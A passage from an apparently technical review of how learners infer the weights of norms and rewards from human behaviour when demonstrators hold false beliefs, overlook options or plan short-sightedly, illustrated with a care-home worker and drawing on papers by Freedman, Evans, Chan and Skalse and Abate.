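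For this purpose, a drawback of the subjective count is that it considers only the worst case. Engesser and Ciabattoni argue that assuming the best case would be unrealistic, and that an average would be unjustified because the possible situations need not be equally likely. A minimum-violation planner, by contrast, weighs each outcome by its probability. If the chance of a cyclist is 0.01 and the car does not move right, a learner that assumes the demonstrator plans this way infers that the norm about cyclists weighs at least 100 times as much as the other norm. It really weighs twice as much. So the learner needs information about how the demonstrator deals with uncertainty as well as what she believes.

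Some norms refer directly to beliefs, such as "do not go in if you cannot rule out that someone is there". A worker who is sure that the room is empty does not break this norm by going in, even if she is wrong. Engesser and Ciabattoni prove that the two counts are the same for every decision if the conditions of all norms concern only the agent's own beliefs, those beliefs are true, and the agent has a definite belief about whether each norm exists. The agent may be unsure about other things, such as whether there is a cyclist. The learner then does not have to choose between the two counts, but it still needs information about the demonstrator's beliefs, because they determine whether a norm applies.

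The worker's next action may reveal what she believed. If she finds the resident in bed, apologizes and leaves, she was probably mistaken, but if she carries on, she probably gives his privacy little weight. *MMToM-QA* (2024), a test of reasoning about people's goals and beliefs, uses similar clues. If someone is still searching for an object but does not go back to a container they walked past, they probably think the object is not in it.

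*Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) shows how to infer goals and beliefs together. An observer starts with a probability for every combination of goal and initial state, and multiplies it by the probability of each observed action given that combination. To simplify the calculation, the model assumes that the agent knows the true state. The observer can therefore use the agent's actions to infer facts the observer cannot see, but cannot conclude that the agent has a false belief, such as the worker's belief about lunch.

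Knowing how someone forms beliefs can be enough to recover what they value. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) gives an example in which a person compares sequences of events but cannot distinguish two of the three possible states. The person knows how likely each state is to follow another and updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule. A learner that models this process correctly can infer how much the person values each sequence, up to a constant. In the care home, the learner would first have to find out why the worker thought the resident was at lunch.

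### Beliefs about which options exist

A choice is evidence about someone's priorities only relative to the alternatives they considered. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper, larger packet in dull packaging. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packets will infer that the shopper prefers flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

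Freedman and colleagues classify such errors by how the set of options the robot assumes compares with the set the person actually considers, and by whether the person considers the best option. If the person chooses an option outside the assumed set, the error is obvious, and the researchers recommend that the robot fall back on a safe policy. They therefore studied only cases in which the person's choice was in the assumed set.

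The researchers simulated these cases in four 20-by-20 grids containing lava and a goal. In each case, a simulated person chose the best route they knew, and the robot inferred how much the person cared about avoiding lava and keeping the trip short. The researchers measured regret, which is how much more reward the robot would have earned if it had inferred the person's preferences from the correct set of options, so negative regret means the error helped.

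| Class | The robot's set of options, compared with the person's | Does the person consider the best option? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Smaller | Yes | 0.04 |
| A2 | Larger | Yes | −0.04 |
| A3 | Overlapping | Yes | −0.001 |
| B2 | Larger | No | 0.228 |
| B3 | Overlapping | No | 2.059 |

The errors were nearly harmless on average when the person considered the best option. Freedman and colleagues proved that the expected regret is zero for A1 and A2 together. A person may make the same choice from two different sets of options. If the robot loses reward by assuming one set when the other is correct, it gains exactly as much in the reverse case. If both cases are equally likely, the gains and losses cancel out, but the error can still do harm in a particular case.

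In class B3, the person's choice can be the worst option in the robot's set, and the robot may then infer the opposite of what the person wants. In one example, the person knew only two bad routes and took the slightly better one. Every other route in the robot's set was shorter and crossed less lava, so the robot inferred that the person liked long trips and lava. Errors this severe were rare. The median regret was zero in every class, but the highest was 24.7 in B3, compared with 1.6 in B2.

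A similar problem arises in the care home if a new worker does not know that she can speak to residents through a loudspeaker. Suppose her weight on privacy is 5, and she enters because she expects eight steps of ringing if she waits. The learner's model of her choices includes the loudspeaker, which would have broken neither of the rules on its list. An exact planner with that option would break the privacy rule only if the rule had zero weight, so the learner infers a privacy weight of zero. If she had waited instead, it would have inferred a weight of zero on the ringing.

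A learner of norm weights cannot err as badly as the robot that inferred someone liked lava, because weights cannot be negative. But it can still reverse a ranking. The new worker thinks an intrusion is five times as bad as a step of ringing, while the learner infers that an intrusion is not bad at all.

Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large set of options because this makes the mostly harmless class A2 more likely and B3 less likely. This is good advice if the person knows about the best option, but if she doesn't, as with the loudspeaker, a larger set puts the learner in class B2, where the errors did some harm on average. Their experiments cannot show how often this happens in practice because they mostly chose the sets of options at random, as they acknowledge. When they simulated a person who considered only routes that ended at the goal, and so overlooked one that avoided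 the lava, the regret was 0.67. It would be safer to ask the worker whether she knows about the loudspeaker before inferring anything from the fact that she didn't use it.

### Beliefs about what the rules are

A worker may also be mistaken about the rules themselves. Suppose she thinks the privacy rule does not apply while a bell is ringing. She goes straight in, like the worker who never noticed the closed door. She then seems to give privacy a weight below 1, even if she would wait up to ten steps once a colleague told her there is no such exception.

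If the demonstrator is unsure whether the rule applies, the learner again observes only a product, here the weight she gives the rule times the probability she assigns to its applying. Suppose she gives privacy a weight of 20, thinks there is a 30% chance that the home has a privacy rule, and believes that going in is not wrong if there is no such rule. She then acts like someone who is certain of the rule and gives it a weight of 6.

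Engesser and Ciabattoni's logic can represent such beliefs, since its agents can have beliefs about norms as well as facts. A car that cannot rule out a cyclist may be prohibited from moving right without believing that it is, because it may not know about the norm. If an agent has no belief about whether a norm exists, the subjective count includes the norm as the worst case. This does not always describe people accurately, since a worker who has never heard of a rule does not plan around it. To describe her correctly, the learner has to represent her as believing that the rule does not exist.

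### Beliefs that change as the person learns

Most methods assume that the demonstrator's beliefs stay the same during observation. Suppose the worker from the start of this section, whose weight on injury is 200, begins with a believed risk of 0.02, as though she had seen one injury on 50 occasions. The true risk is 0.2, so an observer who assumes she knows it would infer a weight of 20 from her choices. After 50 more occasions with ten injuries, she estimates the risk at 11/100, or 0.11, and the inferred weight rises to 110. After another 400 occasions with 80 injuries, her estimate is 91/500, or 0.182, and the inferred weight is 182. The observer might think that she had come to care about nine times as much about injuries, when only her estimate of the risk had changed.

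*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) analyzes what an observer can infer from someone who is still learning to act well. It first considers a demonstrator with no regret in the long run, meaning that the average reward she loses per step, compared with always taking the best action, shrinks toward zero. The observer can then learn which action is best by guessing that it is the one she took last. With a single state and rewards between 0 and 1, the observer's guesses lose at most 1 more in total than her actions do.

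However, the observer cannot generally learn how much better that action is. The proof considers a demonstrator who takes the same action every time. The other actions may be just as good or worthless, and she behaves the same in both cases, so any estimate will be far from the truth in at least one of them. A worker who always goes in may likewise think that entering is slightly or enormously better than waiting. To tell which, the observer needs her to choose the worse option sometimes, in a way that depends on how much worse it is.

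A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator does this. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that she chooses according to her current estimate of each action's reward, and that her estimates approach the true rewards. The observer counts how often she has taken each action and calculates

R(a) − R(b) = (1/β) · log(share of a / share of b)

where β is the constant in her Boltzmann rule. If β is 1 and she waits on 80% of visits and enters on 20%, waiting is better than entering by log 4, or about 1.39. Her early mistakes distort these shares, but their influence fades as she makes more choices. If the total error in her own estimates grows no faster than the square root of the number of choices, then so does the observer's total error, apart from a logarithmic factor, and the average error per choice approaches zero. The guarantee applies only once she has tried every action, and it becomes weaker if she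 takes some of them very rarely.

These guarantees are theoretical, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues have not tested the method on people. They concede that their model does not capture people's limited rationality, because a perfectly Boltzmann-rational agent would have to know the exact value of every action. They also leave open whether an observer can match a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator's whole pattern of choices with a similarly small error.

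With several states, their method recovers the long-run value of each action, which combines the weights of the rules with the probabilities of breaking them. To infer the weights from these values, the learner needs the right probabilities. It can use the true ones if the demonstrator's estimates have become accurate, as the theorem assumes. But a worker may never find out how often residents are injured, perhaps because most injuries happen on other shifts and nobody tells her about them. If she keeps believing the risk is 0.02, the learner will infer a weight of 20 however long it watches.

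## Demonstrators who look only a short way ahead

A worker may know every rule and judge every risk correctly, yet think only about the next few minutes. Violations that lie further ahead then count for less in her decisions than the learner assumes. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, describe three ways to model how much an event t steps ahead counts, compared with the same event now:

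- **Exponential discounting** gives it a weight of γ^t. With a low discount factor such as 0.5, an event ten steps ahead counts for about a thousandth.
- **A fixed horizon** counts everything in the next h steps fully and ignores everything after that.
- **Hyperbolic discounting** gives it a weight of 1/(1 + κt), which falls quickly at first and slowly later. With κ = 1, an event counts for half after one step and for an eleventh after ten.

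Inverse norm conflict resolution uses exponential discounting, with a discount factor that the learner and the demonstrator are assumed to share. Behavioral scientists have found in many studies that hyperbolic discounting describes people better.

### How the wrong discount factor changes a weight

Call the demonstrator's discount factor γ_d and the learner's γ_l. At the closed door, the worker is indifferent between entering and waiting k steps when her privacy weight w_P equals S(γ_d, k), the discounted penalty for k steps of ringing. The learner takes the same indifference to mean that w_P equals S(γ_l, k). Therefore

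inferred w_P = true w_P × S(γ_l, k) / S(γ_d, k)

The table gives this multiplier for a learner that assumes 0.99.

| Length of the wait | γ_d = 0.5 | γ_d = 0.9 | γ_d = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 steps | 2.5 | 1.2 | 0.98 |
| 20 steps | 9.1 | 2.1 | 0.92 |
| 100 steps | 31.7 | 6.3 | 0.67 |
| Forever | 50 | 10 | 0.1 |

The multiplier is close to 1 for brief violations, so the discount factor has little effect. For permanent violations, the multiplier is (1 − γ_d)/(1 − γ_l).

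In the last column, the learner rather than the demonstrator is short-sighted, and it infers weights that are too low. This could easily happen in practice. If a step lasts one minute, a discount factor of 0.99 makes a violation at the same time tomorrow count for less than a millionth of a violation now, and many people plan further ahead than that.

Suppose a worker has a discount factor of 0.5 and a privacy weight of 1.9. Her discounted penalty is 1.875 for four steps of ringing and 1.9375 for five, so she waits when she expects four steps but enters when she expects five. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.99 calculates these penalties as 3.94 and 4.90, and infers a weight between the two, which is more than twice her true weight.

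If her weight on intrusion were 2 or more, she would never enter, because her total penalty for ringing would stay below 2 however long the wait. A learner that saw her wait 100 steps would infer a weight above 63. She would look like the worker who refuses on principle to go in uninvited, although she might consider an intrusion only twice as bad as one step of ringing.

Because the error depends on how long violations last, it can also reverse the ranking of two rules. Suppose the worker with the privacy weight of 1.9 gives a weight of 3 to not interrupting residents' meals. If the learner has seen the meal rule only in conflicts that lasted a single step, it infers that weight correctly. But it infers a privacy weight of about 4.4, so it wrongly ranks privacy above undisturbed meals.

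When a violation lies entirely in the future, short-sightedness lowers the inferred weight instead. Suppose a worker can either go in uninvited now or let a resident's medicine be late for one step, ten steps from now. If her discount factor γ_d is 0.9, she counts that lateness at 0.35 of its full weight. If the learner assumes a discount factor γ_l of 0.99, it treats her as counting the lateness at 0.90, so it infers a weight for late medicine that is about 0.39 times her true weight. In general, the multiplier for a single violation t steps ahead is (γ_d/γ_l)^t.

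A fixed horizon distorts the inferred weight either very little or a great deal. Suppose a worker has a privacy weight of 5.4, counts each step of ringing within her horizon as 1, and ignores later steps. If her horizon is ten steps, she waits when the ringing would last five steps and enters when it would last six, and a learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.99 infers the correct range of 4.90 to 5.85. If her horizon is five steps, no wait counts as more than 5, so she never enters. If the medicine will be late only after her horizon, she ignores it and the learner infers a weight of zero.

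### Glass that stays on the floor

Kasenberg and Scheutz tested their planner on a second version of the broken-glass scenario, in which the choice depends heavily on the discount factor. Here the robot can warn the person about the glass, and a person who has been warned can walk into the room without getting hurt. But the person is on the phone, and a fourth norm, with a weight of 5, forbids talking to people while they are speaking. The robot needs one step to reach the person, who will still be on the phone with probability 0.8. If the robot gives the warning and leaves the glass where it is, it breaks the cleaning norm forever:

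5 × 0.99 × 0.8 + 1/(1 − 0.99) = 3.96 + 100 = 103.96

Vacuuming up the glass would damage the robot, which carries a penalty of 200. The robot therefore interrupts the call and never cleans up the glass.

Suppose a learner watches this robot and already knows the weights of the cleaning norm and the phone norm, but assumes a discount factor of 0.999. It calculates the cost of warning and leaving the glass as

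5 × 0.999 × 0.8 + 1/(1 − 0.999) ≈ 1,004

and concludes that the norm against damage weighs more than 1,004. The true weight is 200. The error could be dangerous in other conflicts. If a person faced a 2% chance of injury, with an expected cost of 40,000 × 0.02 = 800, the original robot would accept damage to itself to prevent it. A robot with the inferred weight would not.

The opposite mistake is also possible. A robot that planned with a discount factor of 0.999 would vacuum up the glass, since 200 is less than 1,004, and a learner that assumed 0.99 would infer that the damage norm's weight is below 103.96, when it is actually 200. With the published weights, the robot's choice changes at a discount factor of about 0.9949. Whoever set the damage weight at 200 probably had no opinion on whether the discount factor should be 0.994 or 0.996, but the robot would leave the glass on the floor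 at 0.994 and vacuum it up at 0.996.

Kasenberg and Scheutz leave open the possibility that future wrongs should count as much as present ones. If so, a robot needs the demonstrator's discount factor to interpret her behavior, but should use a higher one to plan its own. A robot with the worker's true privacy weight of 1.9 and a discount factor of 0.99 would enter when it expected two steps of ringing, while she waits for up to four. This is an improvement if her short-sightedness is a mistake and she would regret the long waits on reflection. But if she really thinks that later ringing matters less, the robot is overruling her. The robot cannot tell which is true from her choices at the door, because they are the same in both cases.

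### Plans that people abandon

Sometimes behavior does give a clue. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit. Throwing away cigarettes or avoiding the shop that sells them would be evidence of that wish.

Hyperbolic discounting can produce such conflicts within one person. Evans and colleagues consider someone who multiplies the value of a reward d days away by 1/(1 + d). This person takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow, which is worth only $55 to them now. They also prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, because these are worth about $3.44 and $3.23 now. But when the thirtieth day comes, they take the $100. Exponential discounting is the only form of discounting that never causes such reversals.

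How someone with changing preferences behaves depends on whether they foresee the change. Skalse and Abate distinguish three kinds of planner, using the example of a person who might buy a gym membership and then not exercise. The same numbers can describe a conflict between rules. Suppose a bedridden resident needs turning to prevent a pressure sore, and κ is 1. Fetching the hoist makes noise now (weight 1), turning him disturbs his sleep one step later (weight 16), and if nobody turns him he gets the sore at the step after that (weight 30). At the start, the worker compares

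fetching the hoist and turning him: 1 + 16/2 = 9

leaving him: 30/3 = 10

and prefers to turn him. Once she has fetched the hoist, turning him costs 16 and leaving him costs 30/2 = 15, so she now prefers to leave him.

- A **resolute** worker keeps to her original plan. She fetches the hoist and turns him.
- A **naive** worker doesn't foresee that her preference will change. She fetches the hoist and then leaves him.
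- A **sophisticated** worker knows that she would not go through with it, so she saves herself the noise and never fetches the hoist.

All three have the same weights. Suppose a learner knows the weights of the noise and the sore, and assumes exponential discounting at 0.99. From the sophisticated worker, it infers that disturbing the resident's sleep has a weight above 28.7, when the true weight is 16. No weight fits the naive worker's behavior, because fetching the hoist makes sense only if the weight is below 28.7, and leaving him unturned afterwards makes sense only if it is above 29.7. The learner has to treat one of these actions as a random error, although together they are good evidence that she meant to turn him and put it off.

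#### A learner that allows for temptation

Evans and colleagues built a learner that can interpret such behavior. It assumes that people make Boltzmann-rational choices. For an action a in state s, considered at a delay of d steps, the expected utility is

EU_d(s, a) = U(s, a)/(1 + κd) + E[ EU_{d+1}(s′, a′) ]

Here U is the utility of the action itself, and s′ and a′ are the next state and action. When the person acts, d is zero. The two kinds of planner differ only in how they predict a′. A naive planner expects to choose it with a delay of d + 1, as if the choice were still in the future, while a sophisticated planner correctly expects to choose it with a delay of zero.

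The learner considers many combinations of utilities, beliefs, discounting, noise and type of planner, and calculates the probability of each given the person's actions. In one example, a person takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café but goes into a donut store on the way. The learner infers that the person either acts very randomly or is a naive planner. If the person is naive, they must value the café more than the donuts, since they set out for it, but not by enough to resist the donuts when they pass the store. Another person takes a longer route to the café to avoid the donut store, as a sophisticated planner would.

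In a third example, the same person chose the donut store twice and the café once, taking the longer route. The learner gave a probability of 0.59 that this person preferred the café. A learner that did not model time inconsistency inferred a preference for donuts and had to treat the café trip as noise.

Evans and colleagues also asked people to interpret the same behavior. A group of 120 participants, who knew that the person had previously chosen the café, rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the most plausible explanation of the route. Another 71 participants, who did not know of any earlier choices, wrote their own explanations. They more often mentioned false beliefs, such as not knowing about a closer store, or a preference for one donut store over the other. The learner gave the highest scores to the same three kinds of explanation. For the third example, 54% of 50 participants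 thought the person preferred the café.

That last figure is weak support because its margin of error is 7 percentage points, so the participants may have been evenly split. The people in the stories were invented, so the experiments could test whether the learner interprets behavior as other people do, but not whether either interpretation was true. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the field needs a better standard than human guesses. Still, their results show convincingly that a learner need not treat the most frequent choice as the preferred one.

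This matters for rules because short-term temptations often conflict with them. A worker who means to knock and wait but often gives in to the noise of the bell may intrude more often than she waits. If she also asks a colleague to answer the bell, or takes her break at the other end of the building, a learner that allows for sophisticated planning can treat this as evidence that she cares about privacy, while inverse norm conflict resolution can treat it only as an unexplained deviation.

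### When short-sightedness makes inference easier

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan simulated people with various biases, including several kinds of short-sightedness. They used simulations because nobody knows a real person's reward function, and inferring it would require assumptions about the biases they were studying.

They started from the Bellman equation, which defines the value V of a state for a perfectly rational planner:

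V(s) = max_a Σ_{s′} P(s, a, s′) · [ r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ]

Here r is the reward for moving from s to s′ by action a. Each bias changes one part of the equation.

| Part changed | Resulting bias |
|---|---|
| The maximum over actions | Noisy choices (Boltzmann rationality) |
| The transition probabilities P | Optimism, pessimism or a mistaken sense of control |
| The reward r | Unequal sensitivity to gains and losses |
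| The sum of present and future reward | Caring mostly about the most intense moment |
| The discounting | A low γ, a horizon of h steps or hyperbolic discounting |

The first tests used 20 random environments with ten states and two actions. Three of the states gave rewards, each with four possible values, so there were 64 possible reward functions. The learner received the bias, its strength, and 3, 15 or 30 steps of behavior, and used Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each reward function. Chan and colleagues scored it by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward function, so lower scores are better. A learner that gave all 64 equal probability would score log 64, or about 4.16.

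With 30 steps of behavior, the learner did better with a biased person than with a perfectly rational one for at least one strength of every bias except unequal sensitivity to gains and losses. The researchers compared each bias at its most helpful strength, and optimism helped most. Extreme versions of the biases often made inference worse. Short-sightedness can therefore help a learner, but the study does not show how often people's actual short-sightedness does.

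A test on a five-by-five grid of ice, holes and two rewards showed why short-sighted planning can help a learner infer what a demonstrator values. A rational demonstrator always took a detour around a hole to reach the larger reward, whether the smaller one was worth 1 or nothing. A demonstrator who planned only five steps ahead went for the smaller reward when it was worth 1, so the learner could tell from that choice whether the smaller reward had any value.

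Chan and colleagues found the same in a driving simulation. A driver wanted to merge between two slower cars while keeping up speed, and the learner had to infer which of four weights the driver gave to speed. Assigning equal probability to all four would give a log loss of log 4, or 1.386.

| Driver's planning horizon | Log loss | Similarity of estimated and true weights (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
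| 3 steps | 0.690 | 0.999 |
| 5 steps | 0.824 | 0.940 |
| 7 steps | 1.383 | 0.350 |

Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way however much they valued speed, so the learner found out almost nothing about that preference. Among the more short-sighted drivers, those who valued speed highly overtook by leaving the road, and the others merged. A log loss of 0.690 is about what a learner would get by narrowing four possibilities down to two. The similarity figures come from a second estimation method, which the researchers started from the true weights to keep it from getting stuck at a poor solution. In practice, a learner would not know those weights.

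#### The cost of assuming noisy rationality

All these benefits depend on the learner having a correct model of the bias. A learner that wrongly assumed Boltzmann rationality could have a higher log loss than one that ignored the behavior and kept its initial probabilities. In the grid, a person who planned at most four steps ahead headed for a nearby reward because the better one was too far away to consider. This learner inferred that the nearby reward was worth almost as much as the better one.

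The example of the care worker at the door reproduces both findings. Suppose the bell will ring forever unless someone goes in, and the worker's privacy weight is equally likely to be 1, 1.5, 3 or 10. With a discount factor of 0.99, the penalty for endless ringing is 100, so she enters whatever her weight is. Her choice gives the learner no information about her weight, and the learner's log loss stays at 1.39. With a discount factor of 0.5, the penalty is only 2, so she enters if her weight is 1 or 1.5 and stays outside if it is 3 or 10. A learner given her discount factor can then rule out two of the four weights, and its log loss falls to 0.69.

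A learner that assumes 0.99 and Boltzmann rationality (with a constant of 1) predicts that she will enter with any of the four weights. If she stays outside, the learner treats this as a mistake, which it calculates is about 1,100 times as likely with a weight of 10 as with a weight of 3. If her weight is actually 3, the learner assigns that weight a probability below 0.1% after a single visit. Its log loss, averaged over the four possible weights, is 2.44, which is worse than if it had not observed her at all.

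The model of the bias does not have to be exact. In many of the tests, a learner that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength still did better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. It also did better when it modeled a person with a fixed horizon as having a low discount factor, or the other way round. This suggests that, when inferring rule weights, a rough allowance for short-sightedness is better than none. Chan and colleagues caution that most of their environments were small and artificial, and that a learner needs a precise model to benefit from a bias rather than merely avoid harm. They also suggest training people to act short-sightedly when demonstrating tasks to robots, though they have not tried this with anyone.

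### Learning how far ahead someone looks

A learner cannot simply look up people's discount factor because published estimates vary widely, as Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They also prove that even a tiny error in the discount factor can badly distort an unrestricted reward function. The learner can instead infer the discount factor together with the weights.

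The learner cannot infer both the worker's privacy weight and her discount factor from her behavior at a single door. A worker who waits for four steps and enters at five may have a privacy weight of 1.9 and a discount factor of 0.5, or a weight of 4.4 and a discount factor of 0.99. To separate the two, the learner has to compare conflicts of different lengths. Suppose it has already inferred from one-step choices that each step of late medicine weighs 2, and it sees the worker go in uninvited to prevent a single late step. Her privacy weight must then be below 2, whatever her discount factor is. Since she also waits through four steps of ringing, her discount factor must be below about 0.54, because otherwise the discounted weights of those four steps would add up to 2 or more.

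Several people who share the same goals but look ahead by different amounts can provide similar evidence. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) studied demonstrators who share a reward function but have different, unknown discount factors. They proved that if the learner assumes the wrong discount factors, either no reward function explains everyone's behavior or the one that does may be wrong. They checked combinations of discount factors at intervals of 0.01 in three simulated tasks. With three demonstrators, only the correct combination allowed any reward function to fit. With two demonstrators in the simplest task, every combination allowed one to fit, and about 40% of the resulting reward functions performed poorly on new tasks.

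The condition that everyone shares the same goals is hard to meet. If two care workers both give privacy a weight of 1.9 but have discount factors of 0.5 and 0.99, the first waits for up to four steps and the second for only one. A learner that knows they agree about privacy can attribute the difference to foresight. In a real care home, the first worker may just care more about privacy.

Another approach is to choose the discount factor that best predicts behavior the learner has not yet seen. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2023), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that when demonstrations are scarce, a learner often imitates an expert better if it assumes a lower discount factor than the expert's real one. A lower discount factor allows fewer policies, so the learner is less likely to fit chance patterns in the data. But if the discount factor is too low, the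 learner plans badly for the long term. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend learning the discount factor and the reward together, by fitting them to some of the demonstrations and testing them on the rest.

This is good advice for imitation, but it can produce the wrong rule weights. The measure of success is how well the resulting policy performs by the expert's standards, so a false discount factor paired with a false reward can count as the best answer. In the example of the worker's door, a weight of 1.9 with a discount factor of 0.5 predicts every new visit as well as a weight of 4.4 with a discount factor of 0.99. With little data, the procedure may even select a discount factor because it is simple, and any error in it will distort the inferred weights.

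Even a learner that knows how someone discounts may be unable to tell what they would do if they looked further ahead. If people always leave a certain room one step after entering it, adding a reward of 1 for entering and a penalty of 2 for leaving makes no difference to someone with a discount factor of 0.5, because 1 − 0.5 × 2 = 0. Her behavior therefore cannot show whether she has these extra motives. With a discount factor of 0.99, they would add up to −0.98, and she might avoid the room. Skalse and Abate proved that this kind of ambiguity arises in nearly every environment where episodes have a limited length, if the two ways of discounting differ in how much the next step counts compared with the present one. It also affects hyperbolic discounting. It is less of a problem for a learner of norm weights, which can change only the weights on its list and cannot add rewards for entering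 and leaving rooms.

People may not even plan equally far ahead all the time. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) draws on psychological experiments in which models with a limited planning horizon explained people's choices better than models with a full one. In these experiments, the same person also planned further ahead at some points in a task than at others. The paper therefore models a person as a mixture of planners with different horizons, whose proportions depend on the situation.

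Suppose a worker with a privacy weight of 5.4 plans three steps ahead on busy mornings and twenty steps ahead at night. In the mornings she never enters uninvited, because she considers at most three steps of ringing. At night she enters when she expects six steps of ringing. A learner that assumes one fixed horizon would infer that privacy matters far more to her in the mornings, while a learner that lets her horizon vary could explain both shifts with a weight of 5.4. But residents also wash and dress in the mornings, so she may care more about their privacy then, which would lead to the same choices at the door.

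The 2026 model also assumes that people judge what lies beyond their planning horizon by what they have learned from past outcomes. A busy worker who has seen long-ringing bells end in a fall might go in at once without planning that far ahead. A learner that assumed she looked three steps ahead and ignored anything later would then infer that her privacy weight was below 3.

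## What is proved about misspecified reward learning, and what carries over to rule weights

False beliefs and short-sightedness distort inferred weights by factors that one can calculate for a particular door or ward. Two groups of researchers have asked more generally how wrong an inferred reward function can be when the assumed model f differs from the process g that produced the behavior. Skalse and Abate concluded that even very mild differences can cause very large errors in inverse reinforcement learning. Hong and colleagues were more optimistic and expect inferred rewards to improve as models of people improve. Both groups proved theorems about reward functions, and neither considered the weights of rules.

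### Measuring the distance between reward functions

Comparing two reward functions number by number is misleading. Doubling every reward changes the numbers a lot but no choices, whereas rewards of 0.001 and −0.001 are almost equal but express opposite preferences. Skalse and Abate therefore compare how two reward functions rank all possible policies from best to worst. In 2023, Skalse and Abate proved that R₁ and R₂ give the same ranking exactly when some combination of three changes turns one into the other:

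- **Positive scaling** multiplies every reward by the same positive number.
- **Potential shaping** picks a number Φ(s) for every state and sets R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). This works like a loan that the agent receives on reaching a state and repays on leaving it. Over a whole history everything cancels except −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state, so the agent's choices make no difference to it.
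- **Redistribution over successor states** changes the rewards for the possible outcomes of an action but keeps their expected value the same.

As an example of redistribution, suppose a resident who is left alone falls with probability 0.2. A reward of −10 for a fall and 0 otherwise has an expected value of −2, and so does a reward of 3,990 for a fall and −1,000 otherwise. A worker who knows the probability behaves the same way under either reward.

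To measure partial disagreement, Skalse and Abate use a distance called STARC. Among all the reward functions that shaping and redistribution can produce from R, take the one with the smallest norm (the square root of the sum of its squared rewards) and divide it by that norm. If s(R) is the result, the distance is

d(R₁, R₂) = ½ ‖s(R₁) − s(R₂)‖

A distance of 0 means that the two reward functions rank all policies identically, and 1 means that their rankings are exactly opposite. Most pairs of reward functions are nearly unrelated, with a distance of about 0.5. The distance also bounds the harm from using the wrong reward function. If an agent switches to a policy that R₂ ranks at least as high, the loss under R₁, as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies, is at most a constant times d.

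### Which false models are harmless

Skalse and Abate call a model f robust to g, with tolerance ε, if the learner ends up within ε of the true reward function for every reward function the demonstrator might have. A false model that gives the right answer for one person by chance is therefore not robust, as with the trainee whose own weight happened to match her colleague's.

The table shows which false assumptions are harmless when the learner has unlimited data. The third model, maximum causal entropy, describes a person who values both reward and randomness in her own choices.

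| Model the learner assumes | Harmless if only the optimal policies must be right | Harmless if the whole ranking must be right |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly optimal | Nothing | Nothing |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any process that gives every action some probability and the best actions the highest | A wrong constant β |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | A wrong weight on randomness |

The optimality model assumes that the person acts optimally, so the learner infers a reward function that makes the observed actions optimal. If the model is false, some of those actions are not optimal under the true reward function, so the inferred reward function has the wrong optimal actions.

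The Boltzmann model is more robust to misspecification. Doubling β has the same effect on behavior as doubling every reward, so a learner with the wrong β still infers the correct ranking, though at the wrong scale. If only the optimal policies matter, the learner only needs to identify the best action in each state, which it can do whenever the person takes that action most often.

Skalse and Abate also described every misspecification that the Boltzmann model is robust to. In each case, the demonstrator behaves exactly as the model predicts for someone with a slightly different reward function, so that g(R) = f(t(R)) for some t that moves R by at most ε. The trainee who copies her colleague fits this form, with t changing her weight from 10 to 5.4. Many real departures from rationality do not fit it, because the model would not predict the same behavior for any reward function close to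 the true one.

### Tiny errors with large effects

Skalse and Abate proved in 2024 that a nearly correct discount factor and nearly correct transition probabilities do not guarantee a nearly correct reward function. In 2023, they had presumed otherwise and left the question for later. If the learner's discount factor or transition probabilities differ at all from the demonstrator's, the Boltzmann model is not robust for any tolerance below 0.5. For discount factors, the only condition is that actions affect what happens next in at least one state.

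The proof for discount factors uses potential shaping, as in the earlier example of a room that people always leave one step after entering. Adding a reward of 990 for entering and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving has no net effect at a discount factor of 0.99, but at 0.98 it leaves a net gain of 10. Multiplying both by 100 would raise that gain to 1,000. However close the two discount factors are, a large enough reward and penalty can produce a net gain that outweighs every other reward in the environment.

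The learner therefore cannot be right about every demonstrator. Two demonstrators can have reward functions that lead to identical behavior at 0.99 but opposite rankings at 0.98. The learner gives the same answer for both. The two reward functions are 1 apart, so that answer is at least 0.5 away from at least one of them.

Redistribution causes the same problem for transition probabilities. If the probability of a fall is 0.21 instead of 0.2, the reward function with −10 for a fall gives an expected reward of −2.1. The one with 3,990 and −1,000 gives

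0.21 × 3,990 − 0.79 × 1,000 = 47.9

so leaving the resident alone now looks attractive. A small misjudgment of the risk has made two previously equivalent reward functions disagree completely about whether to leave him.

Skalse and Abate also proved that when the observed policy is slightly off, no continuous model, meaning one in which small changes in reward cause only small changes in behavior, can guarantee a small error in the inferred reward. If all the rewards in any reward function shrink almost to zero, a Boltzmann-rational person acts nearly at random, and would act almost the same way if every reward had the opposite sign, even though the two reward functions give opposite rankings. Excluding reward functions with a small norm does not help, since one can add the same large shaping term to both.

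These are worst-case results, so a single pair of reward functions can rule out a guarantee. In their longer paper, Skalse and Abate acknowledge that few people are likely to have rewards this close to zero. The theorems do not show how often large errors occur, and rewards of 3,990 for a fall and −1,000 for safety are implausible for a care worker.

### A bound under smoother assumptions

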